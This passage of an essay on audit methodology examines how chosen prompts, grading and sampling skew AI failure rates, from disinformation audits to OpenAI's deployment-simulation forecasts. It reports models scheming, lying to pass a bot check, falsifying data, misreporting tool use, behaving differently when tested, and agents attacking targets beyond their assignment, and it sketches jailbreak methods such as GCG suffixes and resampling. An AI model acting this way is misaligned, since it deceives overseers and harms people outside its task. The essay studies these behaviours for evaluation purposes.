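- The four chatbots in the smaller study may have been better than the six it left out. If those four had failed 5% of the time in NewsGuard's test, the other six would have had to fail 53% of the time. Outsiders can't check, because NewsGuard withheld the individual scores.
- NewsGuard counted a false claim repeated with a warning as misinformation. Alyukov and colleagues found 20 replies that cited Pravda websites while describing the claim as unverified or the reports as conflicting, and did not count them as support for disinformation. Counting all 20 would raise their rate from 5% to 10%.
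- Alyukov and colleagues ran their test about seven weeks after NewsGuard published. Chatbots that search the web could by then have found NewsGuard's report and the press coverage of it.

Each of these looks too small to explain most of the gap, except perhaps the choice of chatbots. The wording of the prompts is the most likely main cause, but nobody has given the same chatbots both sets of prompts on the same day and graded the replies under both rules.

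The choice of topic also mattered. Alyukov and colleagues counted citations of Pravda websites in *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*. Three broad questions, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine, produced none. On four narrower questions, including one about American bioweapons laboratories in Armenia, Copilot cited Pravda in 28 of its 32 replies. The researchers concluded that chatbots cite such sites when reliable outlets have not covered a subject, and that Russia has probably not manipulated the models. All 416 replies came from 13 questions, each asked 32 times, so they are good evidence about those questions but much weaker evidence about Russian disinformation in general.

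Neither rate estimates how often people get Russian disinformation from a chatbot, because both tests consist entirely of questions about it. All the claims in both tests were also false, so a chatbot that denied everything would have had a perfect score. This problem comes from fact-checking and affects any test that starts from a catalogue of falsehoods, including the analysis by Full Fact (2026), in which the charity asked chatbots about fakes and false claims it had written about. Adding an equal number of surprising but true claims would show whether a chatbot can tell true claims from false ones.

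### What NewsGuard gains, and how it replied

NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem it measures. Four days after publishing the 33% figure, it launched a service that supplies AI companies with data on foreign disinformation and tests their products for it. *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian 'Infection'* (NewsGuard, 2025) describes an experiment, presented in December 2025, in which leading chatbots repeated Russian claims 20% of the time, while a model equipped with NewsGuard's data never did. This commercial interest is a reason to look closely at how NewsGuard chooses prompts, but it doesn't make the findings false. Academics who contradict a famous number also benefit, because they gain attention.

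Press coverage made the number sound more general. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* reported that the chatbots recycled the network's arguments "a third of the time", without mentioning that every prompt was about one of the network's false stories.

In *Is Russia really 'grooming' Western AI?*, an Al Jazeera commentary on the audit, Alyukov objected that NewsGuard had designed two-thirds of its prompts to provoke falsehoods or present them as fact, and had refused to share the prompts with journalists. The journal article adds that NewsGuard confused repeating a claim with flagging it as disinformation. That charge appears to conflict with NewsGuard's published rules, which count a reply as a debunk if it classifies the claim as misinformation. The commentary's complaint is more accurate, because NewsGuard did count a reply as a failure if it repeated a claim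 and merely advised caution.

NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* answers such criticism without naming any study. It calls the leading and malign prompts "a feature, not a bug", because some users arrive with an agenda and some want to mass-produce propaganda. NewsGuard also says that later replications will differ because companies update their chatbots and new debunks appear online, and that it has given researchers fresher prompts on request. The defence of malign prompts is reasonable, but it doesn't justify giving them the same weight in the average as each of the other two types. That average would reflect real use only if a third of the people asking about these stories were propagandists.

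NewsGuard has since begun to report the kinds of prompt separately, at least in some audits. In July 2026, *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) gave results for "typical user" prompts, meaning the neutral and leading ones. Eleven chatbots repeated pro-China falsehoods in 24% of replies in English and 33% in Mandarin. A month later NewsGuard published a test in which seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk such claims 53% of the time (Mediaweek, *Study*, 2026). Failing to debunk can include declining to answer as well as repeating a falsehood, so the 53% is not directly comparable with the 24%.

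Trends in NewsGuard's regular monitor of false claims in the news are also hard to interpret. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports a headline rate of 18% in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025, and its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports just over 28% in January 2026. NewsGuard tests claims that are spreading at the time, so a change in the rate may reflect differences in the difficulty of the claims as well as in the chatbots' performance.

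### Journalists

Journalists sometimes emphasize the favorable number rather than the worst one. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment that the American public broadcaster ran with NewsGuard in July 2026. They asked six chatbots a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, and NPR wrote in its headline that they "did surprisingly well". NewsGuard presented a broadly similar performance as a serious failure in its own July audit, where chatbots repeated about a quarter of the English claims.

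NPR reached its more favorable conclusion by comparing the chatbots with search engines on the same questions. The chatbots left false stories unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did, while the AI summaries that appear above search results did so more often. Google objected that the queries were "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use. This is a good objection to treating the failure rate as typical, but it is much weaker against the comparison, because the chatbots and the search engines faced the same unusual questions.

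When a test covers several kinds of fault, journalists can also choose which figure to put first. In May 2026 the company Forum AI tested four chatbots with more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. About 36% contained a factual error. A reader who remembers only the 90% will probably think the chatbots get nearly everything wrong.

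Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots that used more ordinary questions, about the practicalities of voting. In October, 14% of the answers were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. NPR described the test in November in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*.

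Google's complaint about rare queries would be weak here, since any voter might need to know where or when to vote. Anthropic objected instead that part of the test had used the connection meant for software developers, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. If so, some of the answers came from outside the relevant population, which is the answers voters see. The nonprofit replied that it had found similar results on Claude's website. That largely meets the objection, but testing only the public website would have prevented it. Alyukov and colleagues used the chatbots' public websites for this reason.

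### Red-teamers

Red-teamers try to make a system fail, and each failure counts as a success for them. The share of their attempts that work (the attack success rate) is therefore a poor guide to how often the system fails in ordinary use. Which failures they find depends on who they are and what they think to try.

For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or use collections of red-teaming prompts. Their professional backgrounds affected whether they saw the work as open-ended exploration or as sorting outputs into categories. They focused mostly on single prompts, although some risks arise only over a long conversation or in another language. The researchers also cite earlier work showing that institutions in rich countries create most such collections, largely in English. If nobody on the team thinks of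 a kind of harm, outputs that show it have almost no chance of being selected.

Companies can recruit people who have experienced a particular harm. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, worked with 20 South Koreans who had faced prejudice for attending universities outside Seoul. The participants drew on those experiences to write prompts that brought out the stereotype. All 20 belonged to the stigmatised group, so the study can't show how many of these faults outsiders would have missed.

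The researchers also had to choose their 20 red-teamers from 117 volunteers. They turned away seven who showed signs of trauma, to avoid harming them further. The precaution was sensible, but it excluded people whom the stereotype may have hurt most and whose prompts might have been different.

The makeup of an audit team can affect how outputs are judged as well as which ones are selected. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. If the failure rate rises after an auditor changes the team, the auditor therefore needs further checks to tell whether the new members found worse outputs or graded similar ones more strictly.

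### Users

Users report answers that annoy or harm them, so their complaints are an easy source of real failures. OpenAI built one of its hallucination tests for GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. The company warned that these cases were especially prone to hallucination and did not represent ordinary traffic.

A test built from outputs that users flagged makes the average error rate look too high, but it also leaves out some of the worst mistakes, because people flag the errors they notice and are less likely to notice convincing ones. A wrong date in a reply about someone's home town is easy for them to spot, while an invented court case may fool everyone except a lawyer.

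User reports can also make a new model look better than it is. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of answering any question wrongly, at random, and a test is built from questions where users flagged a wrong answer. The old model's original answers to those questions are all wrong, while a new model of the same quality would get only 10% of them wrong. A fair comparison would have both models answer the questions afresh.

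OpenAI reported that, in its flagged conversations, GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its replies contained a factual error only 3% less often. GPT-5.5 makes more claims per reply, so each reply has more chances to contain an error. For example, if the older model made 10 claims per reply and got 5% of them wrong, 40% of its replies would contain an error. If the new model made 23% fewer errors per claim but made between 12 and 13 claims per reply, about 39% of its replies would. A developer could truthfully advertise either improvement, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing both.

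### Incident lists and anecdotes

OpenAI also publishes accounts of its AI agents misbehaving. Fortune counted 19 by mid-October 2026, in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, most of them from May or June. The list omits the number of agent runs, and 19 incidents would be alarming in ten thousand runs but might be a good record in a billion. Even the number of runs would not be enough to calculate how often the agents misbehave, because the list can include only incidents that someone noticed and the company decided to disclose. Most of the incidents may date from May or June because the agents behaved worse then, or because OpenAI examined those months more carefully.

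Disclosure builds trust in OpenAI and may prevent accusations that it is hiding something, but each new case also invites lawsuits and regulation. This makes the direction of the bias hard to guess. A company can also look more dangerous than its competitors just because it discloses more.

Public incident databases also depend on press attention. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI, groups NewsGuard's Pravda audit with 26 other reports under a single incident, so counting reports would measure how much the press covered it.

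Similar objections apply to research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its developers don't want. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. In one famous anecdote, a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird". Admirers thought she had invented a name for it. Sceptics wondered whether she had only named the water and then the bird, and how many meaningless pairs of signs nobody had written down.

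Summerfield and colleagues argue that researchers on scheming have made similar mistakes, relying on striking anecdotes, omitting control conditions and describing models in terms that presume human-like intentions. One of the best-known anecdotes comes from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. The model told a hired worker that it had a vision impairment, so that the worker would solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. The model could therefore produce such a lie, but readers can't tell how readily it did so without knowing how many attempts the testers made and how much they helped it.

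Later research has partly answered this criticism by reporting rates. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3 model for covert rule-breaking in more than 180 artificial situations. The rate fell from 13% before special training to 0.4% after it. The situations were meant to tempt the model, so these rates don't describe normal use, but the before-and-after comparison is much stronger evidence than a story. OpenAI also replayed real coding tasks from ordinary work inside the company with GPT-5.5, and had a monitor grade the results for misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. The monitor gave 0.01% of them a 3 and none a 4. These rates depend on the monitor's judgement, but they are shares of all the results it graded.

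### When one failure is enough

Some failures matter however rare they are. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal holding Medicare data, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Australia's prime minister called the incident "completely unacceptable" but described its direct effects as minor. Saying that millions of other agent runs had gone well would be no defence. A single confirmed case disproves a claim that something cannot happen, however the critic found it.

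Selective testing is also fair when the people who would cause harm can choose their prompts too. A propagandist will keep rewording a request until it works, so the chatbot's response to the average question matters little to them. If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of success, at least one of three will succeed 87.5% of the time. NewsGuard's malign prompts are therefore more informative about this threat than a random sample of everyday conversations.

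A critic who relies on one failure still has to show that it was real and came from the product people use. The critic also can't use it to rank companies, because anyone who searches one chatbot for a week and another for an hour will probably find more failures in the first.

Publishing failures also helps get them fixed. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them, and Google said some of its answers had changed too. Those queries are now a poor test of either product, because anyone who repeated them would see an improvement even if the companies had fixed nothing else.

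## Matching the selection to the question

A deliberate search for failures and a random sample answer different questions, so auditors need to know their question before they choose outputs. Readers need to check that the published conclusion answers that same question.

### Five questions an audit can ask

| Question | Suitable selection | What the result cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Can this failure happen? | Any, including a deliberate search | That it can't happen, if the search finds nothing |
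| How bad can it get? | A search for the worst cases, with the effort stated | That nothing worse is possible |
| How often does it happen? | A random sample, or one weighted to stand for the population | The rate among outputs outside the sampling frame |
| Which system is better? | The same inputs, number of attempts and grading for each system | Which is better on other kinds of input |
| Has it changed? | The same method of selection and grading both times | That the model changed, if the traffic changed too |

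One confirmed case shows that a failure can happen, but a search that finds none is only weak evidence that it can't. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra some extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier target nearby that the model had no permission to attack. The older GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautioned that this result did not establish that Astra would respect every boundary.

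In the same system card, OpenAI reported a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that supports the caution. AISI put Astra in a different simulated hacking exercise, where it sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment, for example by trying to slip malicious code into other people's open-source software. It misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

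If 3,000 randomly chosen outputs contain no faults, an auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 outputs in the population are faulty. The same result from 3,000 targeted prompts gives no such limit unless the auditor can show that the prompts were at least as likely to cause faults as ordinary use.

To find out how bad a failure can get, someone has to search for the worst case and learn from each attempt. The result depends on how hard they try, so they should report the number of attempts. Gray Swan, a company that builds automated red-teaming tools, tested whether malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads could make the agent do harm. With 15 attempts per scenario, it estimated attack success rates of 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. More attempts can only raise such rates, and a better attacker might do more damage, so the failure could be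 worse than the worst case found.

An auditor needs a random sample to learn how often a failure happens in ordinary use. A set of difficult cases would be very misleading for this purpose, as shown by OpenAI's two harassment rates for GPT-5.5, one of which is more than 300 times the other.

A fair comparison of two systems should give both the same inputs, but those inputs don't always need to be a representative sample. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both Astra and Sol, and a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's results and 73 of Sol's. Neither model had easier tasks, and a gap that large is unlikely to be luck. This result is good evidence that Astra behaves better on coding work inside OpenAI, but weaker evidence about how the models compare in public use, as OpenAI acknowledged.

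A comparison on identical inputs can still be unfair if someone chose the inputs because one of the systems failed on them. OpenAI has a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to do things it should refuse. Automated attackers wrote them to defeat OpenAI's past models, and the company says GPT-5.5 and Sol are therefore expected to score lower than Astra. Astra may well be more robust, but this test exaggerates its lead if the prompts exploit weaknesses that only the older models have.

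Auditing with a narrow set of inputs can also rank systems in the wrong order. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) tested eight models on 200 statements expressing stereotypes, varying the task, the role they gave the model and the wording of the request. They then simulated small audits, each with 200 responses per model, and compared the resulting rankings with the ranking from the full set of suitable responses. Audits that put every statement into one prompt template reversed 20.6% of the pairs of models, compared with 4.8% for audits that drew at random from all the combinations.

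The researchers chose the conditions themselves rather than sampling them from real use, so the full set does not show which model is less biased in practice. There may be no single answer, since when Gan and colleagues presented the same statements in four task formats, the order of the two models depended on the format in 9 of the 28 possible pairs.

An auditor checking for change must decide whether to measure change in the model or in what users experience. Giving the old and new versions the same inputs isolates changes in the model. Drawing a new random sample each month measures users' experience, which can change even when the model doesn't. Suppose a chatbot breaks a rule in 1% of its replies about relationships and 0.1% of its other replies. If relationships go from 5% to 10% of its traffic, its overall violation rate rises from 0.145% to 0.19%, an increase of nearly a third.

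### When attack success rates can be compared

Red-teamers often use attack success rates to argue that one system is safer than another, or that one attack method is stronger. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many of these comparisons are unsound. They object to treating the percentages as measurements, but not to using red-teaming as an "existence proof" that a system can fail.

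They set out two conditions that together make a comparison of two rates meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the rates estimate quantities worth comparing. A medical researcher would not compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one, however many patients took part. The second, measurement validity, requires that each rate accurately estimate its quantity.

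To meet these conditions, red-teamers have to specify what counts as a success, what range of harmful requests their prompts represent and what the attacker is allowed to do. The number of attempts matters especially, because an "attack success rate" is usually the share of harmful requests that the attacker got answered, however many tries each one took.

Chouldechova and colleagues found an invalid comparison in a study by Huang and colleagues of two ways to jailbreak Llama 2, an open model from Meta. One method, GCG, searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request. Huang and colleagues ran 500 steps of this search for each request and then generated one reply. Another AI model, used as a judge, counted 31% of the requests as successes.

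Huang and colleagues' own method leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. They generated 8 replies with each of 49 settings, or 392 replies per request. A scoring model picked the most promising reply, and the judge assessed that one. The success rate was 89%, and they concluded that their method was more effective.

The extra attempts could account for the whole difference. If a single reply has a 1% chance of complying with a harmful request, the chance that at least one of 392 independent replies complies is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. A method that works 1% of the time but gets 392 tries could therefore score three times as high as one that works 31% of the time and gets a single try. The 98% would be lower if the scoring model sometimes picked the wrong reply, but Chouldechova and colleagues found this effect to be modest. They suggest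 a fairer test in which GCG also gets 392 attempts, using strings from different steps of its search.

They also reran the experiment on two Llama 2 models with the same 100 requests, generating 49 replies to each at every setting. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings. But the share of requests with at least one success among their 49 replies rose as the settings became more random.

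These two results are compatible because the same average can come from different spreads of successes across requests. If the model always complies with 20 of the 100 requests and never with the other 80, both the single-reply rate and the best-of-49 rate are 20%. If it has a 20% chance of complying with each of the 100 requests, the single-reply rate is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is almost 100%. More random settings move the model towards the second case, where repeating a request raises the chance of compliance.

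Repeating a harmful request unchanged can work about as well as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent unmodified harmful requests to the smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, with very random sampling, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study with about the same number of attempts, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on that model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

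Real attackers can retry too, so counting the best of many attempts is reasonable if every system or method gets the same number.

The accuracy of the judge also matters. If it catches a share *c* of the real successes and wrongly counts a share *w* of the failures as successes, then on average:

**measured rate = c × true rate + w × (1 − true rate)**

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. For one system, the judge catches 76% of real successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes, so the measured success rate is 46%. For the other, it catches 90% and wrongly counts 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. Overall accuracy doesn't show this difference in the judge's errors, so auditors should publish the rates of both kinds of error for each system.

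The prompts may also not represent what they are supposed to. One set of 160 "harmful" requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps, which a chatbot can answer without breaking any reasonable policy. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten prompts in the set's political activities category and judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of them. A high success rate on such prompts is weak evidence about safety.

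### Forecasting behaviour from real conversations

The most direct test of targeted against representative selection comes from OpenAI. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, published in June 2026, asked which of the two better predicts how a new model will behave after release. Their paper explains and evaluates the method behind OpenAI's traffic estimates, which has five steps:

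1. The researchers randomly sample user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations with an existing model. They keep each conversation up to the sampled message and remove everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the researchers were not already tracking.
4. The researchers add any important new kinds to their list and fix the grading instructions. An AI grader then labels the replies, and the share with each fault becomes the forecast.
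5. After release, the same grader labels real replies from the new model, and the researchers compare the results with the forecast.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4 they forecast 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content or harmful treatment of users, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine mostly concerned deception and similar faults, such as claiming to have finished a task when the model had not.

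The main comparison used OpenAI's difficult prompts, which exist for nine of the categories. It covered three model changes, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, then to GPT-5.2, then to GPT-5.4. In 13 cases, the real rate of a fault rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of these cases, while the difficult prompts did so in 7.

In three of their six misses, the difficult prompts gave no prediction rather than a wrong one. All three concerned extremism, where neither the old nor the new model failed on any of the prompts. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the difficult prompts seven. Giving no prediction is a real weakness in a test, but the evidence that difficult prompts actively mislead is weaker than the overall count of 12 correct against 7 suggests. Across all 27 combinations of category and release, including those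 with small changes, the simulation got 20 directions right and the difficult prompts 16.

Representative sampling can also uncover faults that nobody has thought to test for. GPT-5.1 had a fault that OpenAI calls "calculator hacking", in which it used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues found that their automated audit would have caught this before release. But this was a single, fairly common fault that they already knew about when they ran the check, so the result shows little about how well the audit would find rarer ones.

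### Where the forecasts failed

The simulation did much worse against a very simple rival, the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. Some of its best and worst forecasts explain why:

| Fault, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
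| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting facts the model's own reasoning treats as false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted that false claims about tools would triple, which an assumption of no change would have missed. But it forecast calculator hacking at one twenty-first of its real rate. Assuming no change there would have been wrong by a factor of about three, but would at least have shown that the fault was fairly common.

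Williams and colleagues emphasise that their simulation did better where rates changed a lot. In the 11 GPT-5.4 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it beat the assumption of no change 8 times, compared with 3 times in the other 9. Dividing the results this way favours the simulation, because the assumption of no change is bound to be badly wrong in categories chosen because they changed. A developer also can't know before release which categories those will be.

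Most of the largest errors seem to come from differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT, including how its tools behaved. The researchers checked this by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own traffic. They estimate that a perfect copy of the real environment would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5. If so, better engineering could fix much of the problem.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all its forecasts. With that error, the forecast for a fault that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies would be about 15 or 7. This is accurate enough to distinguish a common fault from a rare one but too rough to predict modest changes, and 9 of the 20 GPT-5.4 rates changed by less than a factor of 1.5.

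The timing of the forecasts also weakens the evidence. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.4. After the release, the team improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before any of its members looked at the results. It then found and corrected errors in the figures used for comparison. The table below gives the p-value at each stage, which is the probability of an advantage at least as large as the one observed if the simulation were no better.

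| Forecasts | Against difficult prompts | Against no change |
|---|---|---|
| Made before release | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| Revised after release, before seeing the results | 0.006 | 0.20 |
| With corrected comparison figures | 0.047 | 0.66 |

Williams and colleagues say the corrected comparison with difficult prompts should not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the results. Only the March forecasts were true predictions of an unreleased model, and their advantage could easily be due to chance. The difficult prompts were also at a disadvantage when predicting exact rates, because the researchers had to convert failure rates on those prompts into rates in traffic with a formula fitted to just three earlier models.

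OpenAI developed the method, tested it on its own private data and graded the replies with its own model. Outsiders can't repeat the test, although Williams and colleagues got rougher but still useful forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations. OpenAI also used the same grader before and after release, so if the grader never detects a certain kind of deception, the measured rate will be zero both times and the forecast will look perfect.

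The team published results that weakened its case, and one error it corrected had made the simulation look better. Its evidence supports using representative conversations to estimate how often known faults occur, and probably to predict the direction of large changes. The evidence doesn't yet show that the method predicts exact rates better than repeating the last model's figures.

The study also found that, in the typical category, the failure rate varied more within the life of a single model than it changed from one model to the next. Some of this variation may come from changes to ChatGPT's instructions during those periods rather than from users. Even so, an auditor who compares one week before a release with one week after could easily mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the new model.

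### Models that recognise a test

Targeted tests can introduce a second bias if the model distinguishes them from real use, a capability that *EvalDetectBench* (2026) calls evaluation awareness. An early sign appeared in 2024, when Claude 3 Opus was tested on finding a sentence hidden in a long text. It wrote that someone might have put the sentence there "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention".

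Williams and colleagues measured this capability in GPT-5.2 by giving transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asking whether each came from real use or a test. The copy labeled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones. Its reasoning suggested that it mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or requests to save an answer in a file called solution.py.

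A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. In tests for scheming, GPT-5.2 explicitly mentioned being evaluated in its written reasoning 26.8% of the time, compared with 0.018% in real conversations. On the coding and mathematics tests it never mentioned an alignment evaluation, although the separate copy had identified nearly all of those as tests too. A model may also recognise a test and behave no differently, so *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats recognition and changes in behaviour as separate questions. The gap between 99% and 5% shows that models could behave differently in tests, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

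Some experiments suggest that models' awareness of being tested affects their behaviour. Hobbhahn (2025), a researcher at the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, reported in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that removing this awareness made models do more covert harm and adding it made them do less. If so, a model that recognises a test will look safer than it is.

Difficult prompts push the measured failure rate above the rate in ordinary use, but better behaviour under observation pushes it down. An auditor therefore can't assume that the failure rate on a hard test is an upper limit on the rate in practice.

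Awareness of being tested could also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In AISI's hacking exercise, Astra's reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be simulated. If Astra attacks outside targets only when it has correctly identified them as fake, the exercise exaggerates the danger. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the results. AISI also noted that other companies' models had wrongly described real environments as simulated before going beyond their instructions.

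The problem has grown with newer models. Apollo found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Astra also voiced awareness of being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at its highest reasoning effort. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

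Targeted tests don't have to be this obvious. OpenAI says many of its own avoid the problem because they come from real conversations. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes simulated coding tests that models could barely distinguish from real use of a coding agent by the institute's staff. But the task itself can reveal a test even when the setting is imitated perfectly. Some dangers arise only in high-stakes work that developers probably do not yet give to models, so such a task is good evidence to a capable model that it is being tested.

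Simulations of real work can also make a model suspect it is being tested. In OpenAI's replay of internal coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original work. Several models had produced the original work, so 0.76% is not a strict baseline. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Voiced suspicion therefore doesn't explain Astra's better result, though a model might also suspect a test without writing it down.

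### Failures too rare for a random sample

Random sampling becomes impractical when a failure is extremely rare. Suppose a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations. The chance of finding at least one case in a random sample of one million is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 9.5%. An auditor would need to review about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance. A service that handles a billion conversations would still produce about 100 such failures.

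Grading mistakes, which distort results most when faults are rare, would make the search even harder. OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure faults that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A new kind of fault has to be more common than that to be discovered. In their audit of about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, Williams and colleagues could rule out new kinds of misalignment only if they occurred in more than about 1 in 35,000 conversations, and only by assuming that the audit would notice anything that appeared at least ten times.

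A targeted test can find such failures with far fewer attempts. If red-teamers discover circumstances in which a failure occurs once in 100 attempts, 300 attempts give them a 95% chance of seeing it. They will know that it can happen and can examine how much harm it does, but they still won't know how often those circumstances arise in real use. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for this with weights, which could extend estimates to rarer failures.

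Even a weighted sample of past conversations can't reveal failures that depend on abilities earlier models lacked. If a new agent can make payments and its predecessor couldn't, the old conversations may contain no situation in which it could steal money. Someone has to invent such situations and test the agent in them before release.

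## Obtaining the record from which outputs are drawn

Random sampling from a log can't correct for outputs the log never recorded, such as responses to users who refuse to share their data. Suppose a log lacks the 10% of a chatbot's turns that involve an uploaded file. If 0.5% of those turns are faulty and 0.1% of the rest are, the true fault rate is 0.14%, but a random sample from the log will give an estimate of about 0.1%.

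The error equals the missing share of outputs multiplied by the difference between the fault rates of missing and logged outputs, here 10% × 0.4 percentage points, or 0.04 points. An auditor who knows only the missing share can still calculate that the true rate lies between 0.09%, if every missing output is sound, and 10.09%, if every one is faulty. That range is too wide to be useful for a rare fault, so the auditor needs evidence about the missing outputs. A random sample of a thousand of them would help more than another million outputs from the log.

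### What to count

An auditor can count faults per turn, per conversation, per user or per agent task, and the choice can determine which of two systems looks worse. In this invented example, each system has 1,000 users with 100 turns each.

| | Faulty turns | Users affected | Rate per turn | Rate per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 200 | 10 | 0.2% | 1% |
| System B | 100 | 100 | 0.1% | 10% |

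System A has twice System B's fault rate per turn, but B's faults affect ten times as large a share of users. A's faults affect ten people, 20 times each, while each of B's affects a different person. If one fault does all the damage, as when a chatbot reveals someone's password, the share of users affected matters more. If every repetition adds to the harm, the rate per turn also matters.

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) reports rates of signs of distress per user and per message. About 0.15% of weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and the same share showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Suicidal signs appeared in 0.05% of messages, and signs of attachment in 0.03%. Part of that gap may exist because the message figure for suicide also counts implicit signs.

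Rates for AI agents depend even more on the unit. In *AgentLogs*, Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) collected public records of coding agents on the software platform GitHub. Sessions averaged 45.6 tool calls, such as editing a file or running a command. If one call in a thousand were faulty, independently of the others, a session with 46 calls would have a 4.5% chance of containing a fault. Researchers also define "session" differently. Richards and colleagues use it for one run of the agent, and a task can include several runs, while others use it for a whole conversation between a developer and an agent.

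### When the outputs date from, and what to keep with them

Sampling from a long time window evens out seasonal changes in use, but recent conversations better resemble the traffic a new model will receive. To forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour, Williams and colleagues used conversations with GPT-5.2 from 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026, then compared the forecasts with real traffic from 12 to 26 March. Their later analysis suggested that more recent conversations might have produced better forecasts.

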